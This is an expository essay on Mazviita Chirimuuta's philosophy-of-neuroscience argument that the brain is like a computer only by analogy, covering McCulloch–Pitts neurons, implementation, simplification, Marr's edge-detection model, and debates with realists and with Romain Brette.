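# Mazviita Chirimuuta's "Your Brain Is Like a Computer": function, analogy and simplification

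## The essay and the claim that the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists routinely describe the brain as a kind of computer, with cells that take in signals, perform operations on them and send out results. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer* (2021), the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that this description is popular largely because it lets researchers ignore much of the brain's complexity. Thinking of the brain as a computer gives them a reason to leave most of the detail out of their models. These models often work, but on her account that doesn't show that the brain is a computer, only that it is like one in some respects.

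Chirimuuta trained in vision science, earning a PhD at Cambridge in 2004, and is now a Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at the University of Edinburgh. Her later book, which incorporates the essay, won the Lakatos Award for work in the philosophy of science, as the London School of Economics announced in *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!* (2025).

The essay first appeared as a chapter of *Neural Mechanisms*, a collection that Fabrizio Calzavarini and Marco Viola edited for Springer. Chirimuuta had already presented the argument in Munich, at Rutgers, in Edinburgh and at a 2019 workshop in Valparaíso. In December 2020 she gave it as an invited talk, *Your brain is like a computer* (2020), at The Learning Salon, a weekly forum on biological and artificial learning. A reworked version of the essay became chapter 4 of *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), which MIT Press published open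 access.

Chirimuuta starts with neurocomputational models, which describe part of the nervous system as taking inputs, performing mathematical operations on them and producing outputs. Anyone building such a model has to decide which features of the tissue process information and which merely keep it alive, and comparing the brain to a computer helps them decide. Many neuroscientists take the success of these models as evidence that the brain itself performs the computations in them. Chirimuuta calls this the literal interpretation and rejects it, though she accepts that the models succeed and thinks the computational framework may be indispensable for simplifying the brain. In the book, she calls her position "a doctrine of restraint". Nobody has shown that the biology these models leave out is irrelevant to thinking, so she considers it much too early for a theory of cognition to exclude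 it.

### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts made the comparison exact in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Both belonged to the Chicago circle of Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had tried to write equations for nervous activity directly. His critics in biology kept objecting that his models were too unrealistic to be useful. McCulloch and Pitts idealised just as freely, but their idealised cell also resembled a component of a machine. In a later blog post, *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta describes the approach that overtook Rashevsky's as a hybrid of mathematics and an analogy to a device that people already understood.

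The model neuron has two states, firing and silent. Time advances in steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, the junction between two cells. Some inputs are excitatory and push the cell towards firing, while others are inhibitory and prevent it. The cell fires at one step if, at the step before, the number of active excitatory inputs reached a fixed threshold and no inhibitory input was active. For a cell with excitatory inputs A and B, an inhibitory input C and a threshold θ, writing 1 for active and 0 for silent:

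output(t) = 1 if A(t−1) + B(t−1) ≥ θ and C(t−1) = 0; otherwise output(t) = 0.

When C is inactive, a cell with a threshold of 2 fires only if A and B are both active (logical AND), and a cell with a threshold of 1 fires if either is active (logical OR). When C is active, the cell doesn't fire, regardless of whether A and B are active.

| A | B | C (inhibitory) | Output, threshold 1 | Output, threshold 2 |
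|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A cell with only one excitatory input, A, one inhibitory input, C, and a threshold of 1 computes "A and not C". McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion of temperature to show how such small units combine into larger circuits. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat; if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. If the skin has one receptor for heat and another for cold, the cell for the sensation of heat should fire when the heat receptor fired one step ago, or when the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for the sensation of cold should fire when the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. Four model neurons are enough to do this: one that relays the cold signal with a delay, an AND cell,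 an AND-NOT cell and an OR cell.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that a logical formula describes the behaviour of any net without loops, and that for any formula of the right kind there is a net that behaves as the formula specifies. The right kind excludes formulas that would have a cell fire when nothing had stimulated the net. They also remarked that a net could compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of step-by-step calculation, if it had a tape and the means to read and write on it. Without the tape, a net can compute only some of those things. Gualtiero Piccinini (2004) complains that later writers often credit McCulloch and Pitts's paper with a proof that neural nets can compute anything a Turing machine can.

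The theorems also don't determine which net a real nervous system contains. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that different assumptions about the skin's receptors would yield different circuits for the same illusion. In general, many nets fit the same behaviour, but only one of them exists in the head. So even if a circuit reproduces what an animal does, we need further evidence to show that the animal uses it.

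### What the result shows about real brains

In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts were fairly careful on this point. They knew that a real neuron's threshold shifts with recent activity and that learning alters connections. They substituted a fictitious net, with fixed thresholds and fixed wiring, that would behave equivalently. They wrote of this substitution that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

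McCulloch's later statements were bolder. In *The Brain Computing Machine*, McCulloch (1949) likened the brain to a digital machine made of ten billion relays called neurons, and wrote of "computing machines, including brains". He told his audience of electrical engineers that each relay has its own battery, which chemical reactions charge from sugar and oxygen. By 1965, in a remark that Chirimuuta quotes in the book, he stated the literal interpretation outright, saying that man-made machines are not brains but that brains are "a very ill-understood variety of computing machines".

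John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, admired McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theorem but drew a more limited conclusion from it. In lectures published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he listed nerve cells among the components of digital machines, along with toothed wheels, relays and vacuum tubes. He accepted that a net of model neurons can do anything that a person can describe completely and unambiguously in words, and concluded that nerve cells do not need to be as complicated as they are to do such things. But the theorem does not show that the functions McCulloch and Pitts left out of their description of neurons are inessential, or that circuits designed by their method occur in nature.

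Von Neumann also worried about the phrase "anything that a person can describe". His example was recognising a triangle. Three straight lines in a certain arrangement are easy to describe, but people also see triangles with curved sides, triangles with only the corners marked, and triangles made only of shading. The description gets longer with each case, and triangles are a tiny part of what people recognise. He suggested that there may be no description of visual recognition simpler than a wiring diagram of the visual brain. If so, the theorem is true but not much help, because deriving a circuit from it requires a description that nobody has.

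He also thought the idealised neurons missed two aspects of how the nervous system works. A nerve signals blood pressure by the rate of its pulses, not in the digital notation a computer would use. Memory can be built from model neurons, but using several switching cells to store one binary digit is so wasteful that he doubted the brain does it that way.

Pitts seems to have lost some of his confidence in logic. In a note to the chapter, Chirimuuta quotes the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, who worked with Pitts and McCulloch on a 1959 study of the frog's eye. According to Lettvin, Pitts had believed that logic was the key to understanding the world, but the work on the frog's eye led him to conclude that logic was less central than he had expected.

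### Implementation and the rock that adds

Anyone who claims that brains literally compute needs some idea of what it is for a physical system to compute. Mathematics doesn't supply this, since a procedure for addition is an abstract object and a cash register is a physical one. Philosophers say that a physical system "implements" a computation when it carries that computation out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes "abstract" from "concrete" computation in the same way, and treats the link between them as a question outside the mathematical theory.

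An obvious proposal is that a system implements a computation if its physical states can be matched, step for step, with the stages of the computation. Andrew Richmond's *How Computation Explains* illustrates this with a calculator. When someone presses 5, then 7, and the display shows 12, the calculator has gone from states that correspond to 5 and 7 to one that corresponds to 12, so it has added.

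Suppose someone watches a rock for three seconds and calls its state "5" in the first second, "7" in the next and "12" in the last. By the same standard, the rock has added too. Any numbers would do, as would any object that has been in three states over three seconds, and dividing the time more finely allows much longer computations. Loose criteria for implementation therefore make almost every object compute almost anything, which is known as the triviality problem. Oron Shagrir recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised this problem against theories on which having a mind is a matter of having the right computational structure.

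Richmond explains how the problem would also damage ordinary neuroscience. Researchers argue over which computation a part of the brain performs. For instance, one hypothesis about colour vision is that the visual system computes differences between the signals from the eye's colour-sensitive cone cells, and a rival hypothesis is that it only sums them. If the brain trivially performs both computations, there is nothing to argue about. And if a rock performs the same addition as a brain, that addition can't explain why the brain can do arithmetic and the rock can't.

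Most philosophers who hold that brains compute respond by tightening the criteria for implementing a computation. Frances Egan (2012) quotes David Chalmers's definition, which groups a system's physical states into types and pairs these one-to-one with the formal states of the computation. The causal transitions between the physical states must mirror the formal ones, including transitions that would have occurred had the system started in a different state. The calculator meets this requirement because it would have shown 9 if someone had keyed in 5 and 4. The labels on the rock cover only three past seconds and don't determine what the rock would have done with other inputs. In *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* Chalmers argues on these lines that Putnam's argument fails, although it exposes a real gap in the understanding of implementation. Egan instead replies that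 far-fetched implementations don't undermine computational explanation once one considers how an organism uses a computation.

These repairs look promising for the rock, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. In a review of Neal Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Luke Kersten (2026) still finds it harder than one might expect to justify saying that laptops and brains compute but rocks and buckets of water don't. Chirimuuta starts from scientific practice. She remarks in the 2021 chapter that no geologist has claimed that lumps of rock implement computations, whereas many neuroscientists claim to have discovered computations in the brain. Her target is the claim as those scientists make it.

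### One computation in many materials

A calculator with gears and one with transistors can both multiply 653 by 10. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, which means that systems made of different materials can carry out the same function. The AND cell is a simple case, since an engineer can build the same gate from relays or vacuum tubes. Multiple realisation depends on the further assumption of medium independence, that one can specify a computation without mentioning the material that carries it out.

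Multiple realisation matters to the dispute because the literal interpretation implies it. If a brain can think because of the computation it performs, then in principle any material that performs the same computation, living or not, could think too. Whether nature contains good examples is a separate, empirical question. In the book Chirimuuta cites Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's case that the evidence is thin, and also Kenneth Aizawa's more favourable assessment. She says the thin evidence gives people a motive to look for an alternative to the literal interpretation, but she doesn't claim that it refutes that interpretation.

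Chirimuuta doesn't reject multiple realisation altogether. In the 2021 chapter she returns to a distinction from her earlier work between two versions of the idea. The classic version treats the computation as a real level of the brain's organisation, over and above the cells, while her more modest version treats it as a level of explanation. A scientist may describe a brain and a machine by the same function because their differences in material don't matter to the question at hand, though they might matter to a different question.

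### Literal truth, metaphor or analogy

Someone who says that the brain is a computer may mean, as McCulloch did, that brains belong to the same class of computing machines as laptops. On this view, a successful neurocomputational model describes, at least approximately, a computation that the neural tissue performs. Chirimuuta takes this to be the dominant view in neuroscience and the philosophy of cognitive science. As an undergraduate, she first heard the idea that the retina does calculus, and it intrigued her enough that she went into vision research.

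Others take the claim that the brain is a computer as a metaphor. The philosopher Kevin Lande, who defends the literal claim, treats these as the only two choices, so that if the claim is not literally true, it is a mere metaphor and therefore false. Richmond, who does not want to defend the literal claim, points out that calling it a metaphor does not explain why thinking of the brain as a computer has been among the most widespread and apparently successful approaches in recent science.

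In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, a blog post that shares the chapter's title, Chirimuuta offers analogy as an alternative to both. An analogy is a likeness between two things in particular respects, and scientists can reason from it and test what they infer. For Chirimuuta, these respects depend partly on the researcher's aims and techniques, so the likeness is not just a property of the brains and computers themselves. A neuroscientist who treats the models as analogies can keep using them without first settling what it takes for a physical system to compute.

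## How the comparison simplifies the brain, and what it leaves out

The human brain contains around 85 billion neurons and about as many glia, cells that researchers long regarded as little more than glue. A single synapse contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. This complexity is a problem for researchers, and better instruments make it worse by revealing more of it. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate a mammalian cortex in detail on a supercomputer, and Chirimuuta writes that one of its scandals was that it "did not try hard enough to simplify".

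Chirimuuta thinks this need to simplify also explains why the computational framework came to dominate theoretical neuroscience. She grants that a full explanation would include history and sociology and would differ between branches of the field, but she thinks a large part of it is that the framework gives neuroscientists a principled way to decide what to ignore. *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, a commentary on the book chapter, disputes her analogical interpretation but calls this part of the argument "fundamentally correct".

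### Information processing and metabolic support

In the textbook picture, a neuron collects signals from other cells through its branching input fibres, the dendrites. It calculates some function of those signals and sends the result down its output fibre, the axon, as a series of electrical pulses called spikes. This description lets researchers count whatever contributes to the calculation as information processing and the rest as metabolic support. The rest includes not only metabolism but also the glia, the blood vessels and the parts of the immune system that work with the brain.

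Modellers often predict whether a neuron will fire faster or slower using only total excitation minus total inhibition. They can then leave out which chemicals carried the signals, which receptors picked them up and where on the cell the synapses lie. In 1965, Seymour Papert, one of the founders of AI research, called the effect of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron liberating, because it "eliminates all consideration of the detailed biology of the individual cells" from the problem of how the nervous system coordinates behaviour.

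Every experimenter has to separate a target from its background, and Chirimuuta doesn't object to that. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued in the 1930s that most of the supposed background in an organism affects the state of the whole creature. Chirimuuta thinks that even someone who agrees with Goldstein can accept the separation as a way of directing attention, as long as people remember that they made it.

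The textbook picture also helps sustain the neuron doctrine, the thesis that neurons are the functional units of the nervous system and that their only job is to receive, process and send information. The evidence has been against this doctrine for some time. Theodore Bullock and colleagues set out contrary findings in 2005, and in 2014 the philosopher Rosa Cao proposed counting synapses and glia as functional units too. The dendrites of cortical neurons can produce their own spikes, and researchers have modelled them as miniature neural networks.

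Chirimuuta thinks the doctrine survives because it is so useful. A cortical neuron receives tens of thousands of inputs on average, so nobody can realistically record and model a brain synapse by synapse. Perception and decision-making involve large populations of cells, and if models of whole neurons explain them well enough, researchers have little reason to attempt anything finer. In a note to her 2021 chapter, *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, she describes when leaving out such detail is reasonable. Suppose one model represents each neuron only by its firing rate over time, and another includes some of the cell's anatomy. If the simpler model reproduces the function of interest equally well, it is reasonable to assume for now that the anatomy inside the cell doesn't matter to that function.

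### From a working device back to the brain

Researchers can also start with a task, such as finding the edges in a photograph. They work out which computations would accomplish it, build a program that performs them, and then look for similar patterns of activity and connection in the brain. Vision scientists have taken this approach to study how primates recognise objects, using deep convolutional networks, which are programs that learn to classify images. Chirimuuta writes in *The Details Might Just Matter* that much of this work involves looking for similarities between what makes a visual neuron respond and what activates a node in the network.

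Lettvin defended the strategy in 1988 against critics who objected that artificial networks don't resemble real nervous systems. He argued that even recordings from every part of a cell would be hard to interpret, because "we must know what to look for in order to recognize it". A machine that performs the task at least suggests something to look for. Lettvin called such machines golems and thought a working one was better than total ignorance.

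Rashevsky's equations for nerve excitation and the conditioned reflex did not rely on a comparison with a machine. He took his method from physics, where the theorist first isolates the essential features of a process, accepting some loss of contact with reality, and then restores the complications in order of importance, as second, third and higher approximations. But this requires knowing which features are essential. People who build a machine do know which of its parts are essential to its function. In 1950 the primatologist Solly Zuckerman doubted that a "direct attack on the living organism" would explain the relation of mind to brain, and recommended approaching the question indirectly, through electronics.

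The machine compared with the brain doesn't have to be a computer. Chirimuuta points out that the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, arguably the most successful quantitative model in neuroscience, rests on an analogy between a neuron and a simple electrical circuit. A weakness of Lettvin's strategy is that an edge-finding program shows only one way to find edges, and researchers who use it as a guide will tend to notice whatever in the brain resembles it.

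### Which causes count

Carl Craver and David Kaplan are among the philosophers who hold that neuroscience explains by describing mechanisms, organised sets of parts whose interactions produce a phenomenon such as a type of memory. Critics accused these philosophers of implying that every added detail improves an explanation. Craver and Kaplan replied that only relevant details improve it, and they proposed a test of relevance called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant if intervening on it can change the phenomenon and if intervening on the phenomenon can change the part. A neuron's sodium channels pass this test as parts of the mechanism for firing, because blocking them stops the cell from firing and making the cell fire opens them.

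Chirimuuta finds the test unobjectionable on its face, but asks how anyone could apply it to a brain without some prior idea of what to test. An experimenter can block particular ion channels on selected stretches of membrane, stimulate or block various receptors, or alter the genes for countless proteins. One neuron offers thousands of variables to manipulate, and a small group of neurons offers ten or a hundred times as many. These variables also interact, and just 20 that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million. Neuroscientists start with a hypothesis about what the cell or circuit computes and use it to choose the few variables worth manipulating, rather than working through every combination.

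Craver and Kaplan also have a purely causal explanation of why a complete explanation needn't go all the way down to quarks. A low-level difference drops out if it makes no relevant difference once one holds the higher-level behaviour constant. Philosophers say that the higher-level variable then "screens off" the detail. If H is the higher-level variable, L the low-level detail and Y the outcome, this means that

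P(Y | H, L) = P(Y | H).

Engineers who design aircraft can treat air as a continuous fluid because, once they know its pressure, density and velocity, they would learn nothing more about the lift on a wing from the positions of individual molecules.

If the same were true of neurons, researchers could find the right simplifications through causal experiments alone, by looking for variables that screen off everything below them. Chirimuuta argues that it isn't true of the simplifications they actually use. Neurons don't simply add up their inputs, so the same net excitation can have different effects depending on where the active synapses are on the dendrites. Net excitation therefore doesn't screen off location. An experimenter who relied on the causal test would have to put location back into the model, then the receptors and chemical transmitters, and would never arrive at the simple models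 that computational neuroscientists find most useful. Those scientists leave out such details because they already have a view of what the neuron is for.

This is a good argument about how researchers discover mechanisms, but it leaves Craver and Kaplan's definition of relevance largely intact. Craver had already written in 2013 that identifying functions is a crucial step in discovering mechanisms. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021), by Craver, Glennan and Povich, defends the mutual manipulability test against a different objection, that it confuses causing a phenomenon with being part of it.

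The argument also does not show that the prior idea of function has to be computational. Physiologists needed no theory of computation to know that the heart was a pump. Chirimuuta does not claim that computation is the only possible theory of the nervous system. She calls it the best developed one at present and wants experiments on mechanisms to constrain it.

### Levels of explanation

In her paper *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022), Chirimuuta applies the same reasoning to the habit of explaining the brain at separate levels. The best-known scheme, from the vision scientist David Marr, separates what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs them. Marr introduced the scheme with the example of a cash register. It suits machines well because its levels correspond to the stages in which an engineer designs one. An engineer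 can also treat each component as a black box, attending only to its inputs and outputs, and someone who programs in Python never has to look at the machine code.

It is less clear that a brain divides into levels like this. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, argued in 1962 that any complex organism must be divided this way. A watchmaker is much more likely to finish a watch by making stable subassemblies first, and Simon reasoned that evolution could likewise have produced complex organisms only from stable, fairly independent parts. Chirimuuta doubts that evolution is enough like watchmaking for this argument to work. A trait that evolved for one function often comes to serve another as well, so parts at every level end up influencing one another. She concludes that neuroscientists may still have to use levels, because they might not understand a description closer to the brain's real complexity.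 But she thinks they should stop treating the usefulness of levels as evidence that brains are computers.

Some authors had suggested that modern machines such as deep neural networks are better models for organisms because they are less rigid. Chirimuuta replies that people understand these machines less well than older ones, so comparing a brain to one of them explains less.

### The biology left out

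Artificial neural networks show how much the comparison omits. In most of these networks, the nodes are points with no anatomy, and learning consists of strengthening and weakening the connections between them. In a brain, learning also depends on many processes at scales smaller and larger than the cell. The networks have no equivalent of neurotransmitter chemistry. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), objects that neurons are "so much more than just nodes", since they are living cells with DNA and organelles.

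Any model leaves things out, so the omissions alone don't show that anything important is missing. Chirimuuta suspects that something is, mainly because the line between information processing and metabolic support may not exist in living tissue. Computer designers separate the parts that process information from those that only hold the machine together, but in a cell, signalling and self-maintenance share much of the same chemistry. She draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the small-scale signalling in and between cells matters to cognition beyond its role in carrying out some larger computation. Engineers also build hardware so that use doesn't alter it, whereas cells change materially as they metabolise, which is part of how animals learn.

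In a 2026 paper, *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta adds an argument about the resources that signalling requires. Suppose someone uses a forearm to send signals. If it can only be up or down, each position carries one bit of information. If the receiver can distinguish 16 angles, each position carries four bits, with no extra equipment. The richer code uses fewer resources per bit, but it is harder to transfer to another object because it relies on the way forearms move. Building and running neurons takes a lot of resources, and evolution favoured animals that signalled efficiently. Chirimuuta infers that brains probably use many of the physical and chemical peculiarities of their cells to carry information. If so, a model without those peculiarities leaves out part of the signalling.

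This makes her suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't identify a cognitive ability that depends on any particular omitted detail. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much they can safely leave out, and cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor pressed her to say which omitted features matter, which don't, and why. Chirimuuta could list features known to affect brain function, such as the anatomy and chemistry of neurons, but she said her training in vision science had not prepared her to say much about where to begin looking in the case of consciousness.

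### Learning from a few examples

In the 2021 blog post *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta wrote that the most advanced computer programs had great trouble with one-shot learning, which means learning something from a single example. She suggested that the explanation might lie in the biological details that the brain–computer analogy omits. Her example, which she drew from a 2017 paper by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues, is less convincing now than when she wrote.

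The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a common test of learning from few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI systems now solve more than 96% of the puzzles in the original version. These systems have no metabolism or neurotransmitters, so neither is necessary for inferring many such rules, whatever they contribute to human thought.

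However, solving a puzzle once is fairly weak evidence that a system has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether systems that score well can reuse what they inferred on closely related problems. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested several models on tasks with three examples and ten new grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model much less capable than the best systems, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

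It is harder to compare AI systems with people when the systems have practiced on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that developers can train their systems on material aimed at a fixed set of puzzles. It introduces interactive environments in which the solver must explore to discover the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced these environments as a way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. In March 2026, people solved them reliably within a limited number of actions, while AI systems struggled to do so consistently without substantial outside help.

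So machines have closed much of the gap that Chirimuuta pointed to, and nobody had to add the missing biology. Any remaining gap is in how reliably and efficiently they learn. Her argument about living tissue doesn't depend on this example, but the example shows the risk of treating what machines can't yet do as evidence of what biology contributes. In her 2026 paper, she makes the narrower claim that network models of brain areas learn at very different rates from animals, and that this is unsurprising because the models leave out the chemistry that governs changes in real synapses.

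### Brette's objection to engineering analogies

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further than Chirimuuta and argues that engineering analogies are poorly suited to studying the brain. Engineers use knowledge to build something according to a plan, but evolution has neither knowledge nor plans. Brette prefers to think of the brain as a self-organised, developing community of living entities.

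One of Brette's arguments concerns programming. McCulloch and Pitts's nets can compute any logical function, but only because a modeller is free to choose the connections. The modeller treats the cells' activity as changing while the net runs, and the connection strengths as settings that stay fixed until someone alters them. Brette replies that a brain has no such settings, since the strengths of its synapses change as part of the same process as the cells' activity. Evolution didn't choose the connections either, because the genome specifies proteins and contains no map of the brain. A pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it suitably, but that doesn't make the pile a computer.

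Chirimuuta can accept all of this, because she denies that the brain is literally a computer, and an analogy can hold despite large differences between the things compared as long as researchers keep track of them. She makes much the same point about evolution and design in her 2022 paper. A harder objection for her comes from an earlier paper, *Brains as computers* (2022), in which Brette observes that neuroscientists typically use words from computing as metaphors without making an explicit comparison. If so, they aren't weighing likenesses against differences, as reasoning by analogy requires. Chirimuuta could answer that she is recommending a way to interpret the models, and has never said that most neuroscientists already follow it.

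Chirimuuta and Brette disagree about whether the comparison is worth keeping. Chirimuuta thinks it may be indispensable, because people can't understand the brain without simplifying it drastically. Brette's alternative is to think of the brain as a community of living cells. To replace the comparison, this view would have to help experimenters decide which of the thousands of things they could change in a neuron to try first. If it can do that, Chirimuuta is wrong that neuroscience may need the comparison, though she could still be right about why neuroscientists adopted it.

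## Analogy versus literal computation

Someone could accept Chirimuuta's account of simplification and still hold that brains literally compute. A digital computer runs the same program despite small differences between the magnetic grains on its hard drive, so a description of the program can leave them out and lose nothing. If fine biological detail makes as little difference to thinking, neuroscientists' simplified models could be literally true of the brain. In a note to *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta answers that she has explained only how and why neuroscientists ignore the detail, which may still matter to cognition in animals.

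### Formal realism and formal idealism

The literal interpretation is that the brain itself performs the computations in the best models of it. This rests on what Chirimuuta calls formal realism, the view that the mathematical structure in a successful model is present in the brain whether or not anyone has modelled it. Formal realists also think that the brain has its cognitive abilities because of this structure.

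Formal idealism underlies the analogical interpretation, on which the brain is like the model only in some respects. Formal idealism holds that a model's structure results partly from how scientists simplify processes far more complicated than the model. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Reorienting Realism*, describes success in this kind of research as more a matter of structuring than of discovering structures that already exist. In her view, the brain constrains what scientists can find, so they don't make the structures up. But they always have to decide how to simplify the brain, however much research they do.

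In the book, Chirimuuta compares the formal realist to someone who picks all the leaves off a tree and says that only the trunk and branches are essential. A botanist may find a drawing of the bare tree good enough for many purposes without believing that leaves are inessential.

A homomorphism is a mapping from one system to another that preserves structure. If an analogy were just a homomorphism between a brain and a model, and a system computed a function whenever it had the right structure, then calling the brain analogous to the model would already imply that it computes the same function. The analogical and literal interpretations would be the same. Chirimuuta recognizes this and declines to define analogy as just a homomorphism.

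### From Hesse to Kant

Chirimuuta starts from the work of the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, whose account of analogy in science, developed in the 1950s and 1960s, is still the classic one. In a standard example of the reasoning Hesse described, Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, turn on their axes, have at least one moon and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. Hesse called the shared properties the "positive analogy". The conclusion may be false, but both planets have these properties whether or not anyone compares them.

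Chirimuuta keeps this form of inference but gives it a different basis. She thinks researchers arrive at the likeness between brains and computers by running experiments, averaging the results and choosing a style of mathematical description. In the blog post *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, she explains that she doesn't assume the two have properties in common "just by themselves". She calls what researchers find an ideal pattern, as opposed to a real one, meaning a regularity in the data whose features depend partly on the brain and partly on the people studying it. In the book, she compares this to seeing shapes in a disordered image, except that scientists have some choice about what they see.

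The term "formal idealism" comes from Immanuel Kant, who used it in the *Critique of Pure Reason* as another name for his own position. Kant argued that our knowledge of nature gets its form from our cognitive capacities, and that we can't know things as they are in themselves. Hesse had already suggested in 1961 that Kant saw theoretical science as a source of possible models that nobody could know to be literal descriptions. But Kant thought that all humans share the same basic forms, whereas Chirimuuta's patterns can vary from one laboratory to the next.

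The 2021 essay contrasts only the literal and analogical interpretations. Chirimuuta discusses metaphor in the blog post, in reply to Lande. The analogical interpretation goes further than a metaphor because scientists can test what they infer from it. It also goes further than a heuristic use of the comparison, in which a researcher gets a hypothesis from it and can then forget where the hypothesis came from. Chirimuuta asks what we can learn about the brain from a finished, successful model.

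Chirimuuta's view also differs from Shagrir's claim that brains are "analog-model" computers, though the two are easy to confuse. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) connects computing with modelling, so that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs mirrors a relation in the world. For example, the neurons that hold the eyes in place turn a signal for velocity into a signal for position, and an eye's position is related to its velocity in the same way. The brain itself does the modelling, and the match exists whether or not a scientist notices it. Chirimuuta therefore classifies Shagrir as a formal realist.

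### Finding edges

Her main example comes from Marr, who worked on it with Shimon Ullman. An edge in an image is a place where brightness changes abruptly. One way to find edges is to take each point in turn, add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own brightness. This amounts to applying the weights (1, −2, 1), which approximate a second derivative. In a row of six points that goes from dark to light, assuming that the brightness continues unchanged beyond both ends, the results are:

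| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The result is zero wherever the brightness is uniform, and the edge lies where the sign changes, between positions 3 and 4.

Unfortunately, the same weights respond to specks. A single point of brightness 3 in a dark row produces +3, −6, +3, which looks like two edges. Marr's method therefore blurs the image first, replacing each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, so that nearby points count for more. In two dimensions, a single function combines the blur with the second derivative. It is called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

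∇²G = ((r² − 2σ²)/σ⁴)G, where G = exp(−r²/2σ²).

Here r is the distance from the centre, and σ sets the width of the blur. The function is negative near the centre, crosses zero at r = σ√2, and is positive beyond that, fading towards zero. Reversing the sign, which is a matter of convention, gives a positive centre and a negative surround.

Many cells in the early visual system respond to light in roughly this pattern. Light in the middle of an "on-centre" cell's patch of the visual field excites the cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. "Off-centre" cells do the reverse. Marr wrote in 1982 that it was "not too unreasonable to propose" that X cells, which are found in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay between the retina and the visual cortex), carry this function. On-centre cells would carry the positive values and off-centre cells the negative ones, since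 a cell can't fire at a rate below zero.

Despite the hedge, Chirimuuta counts this as formal realism, and she cites Egan and Shagrir as philosophers who read the example literally. On the literal reading Egan gives in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, the theorist maps physical states of the visual system, perhaps the firing of populations of neurons, to the inputs and outputs of the function. If the mapping holds, the function describes a real property of the system, the causal organisation that enables the animal to detect edges. Egan grants that the description leaves out noise and much else about the cells, but she considers it approximately true and open to revision, as scientific theories usually are.

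### Signal or noise

Chirimuuta went back to the recordings Marr and Ullman had used, which physiologists made from cats in the 1960s and 1970s. In Marr's model, light and dark edges produce responses of the same size. If the row of six points goes from light to dark instead, the results at the edge are −10 and then +10. In the cats' cells, however, a light edge on a grey background produces a stronger response than a dark one, and the peak also depends on whether a bar is moving into or out of the cell's patch of the visual field.

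Marr didn't mention this asymmetry and left it out of the model, in effect treating it as noise. Chirimuuta thinks another scientist would have been equally justified in treating it as signal and choosing a function that reproduced it. She therefore concludes only that researchers can model these cells as computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which is a weaker claim than Marr's. Someone studying edge detection can reasonably ignore the asymmetry and the difference between cells and circuits, though both may matter for other purposes.

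A model that included the asymmetry would fit the cats' responses better, so a scientist could have a good reason to prefer it. This makes the problem different from the familiar puzzle that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data. The philosopher Saul Kripke, for example, imagined a function that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has ever done but differs from it on others. In a note to the 2021 chapter, Chirimuuta says that scientists can dismiss such alternatives because they complicate the mathematics without fitting the data any better.

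A realist could reply that if the second model fits better, it may be closer to the truth, and Marr's may have been a useful first approximation. Later experiments might settle the matter. If cells further along the visual pathway turned out to depend on the difference between light and dark edges, Marr would have been wrong to leave it out of an account of how the cat sees, whatever his aims. Chirimuuta can answer that the improved model would leave out something else, and that someone would again have to decide what to ignore. She has a good case that the recordings alone did not determine Marr's choice, but it is harder to rule out that further facts about the cat could have done so.

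### Kirchhoff's argument from idealisation

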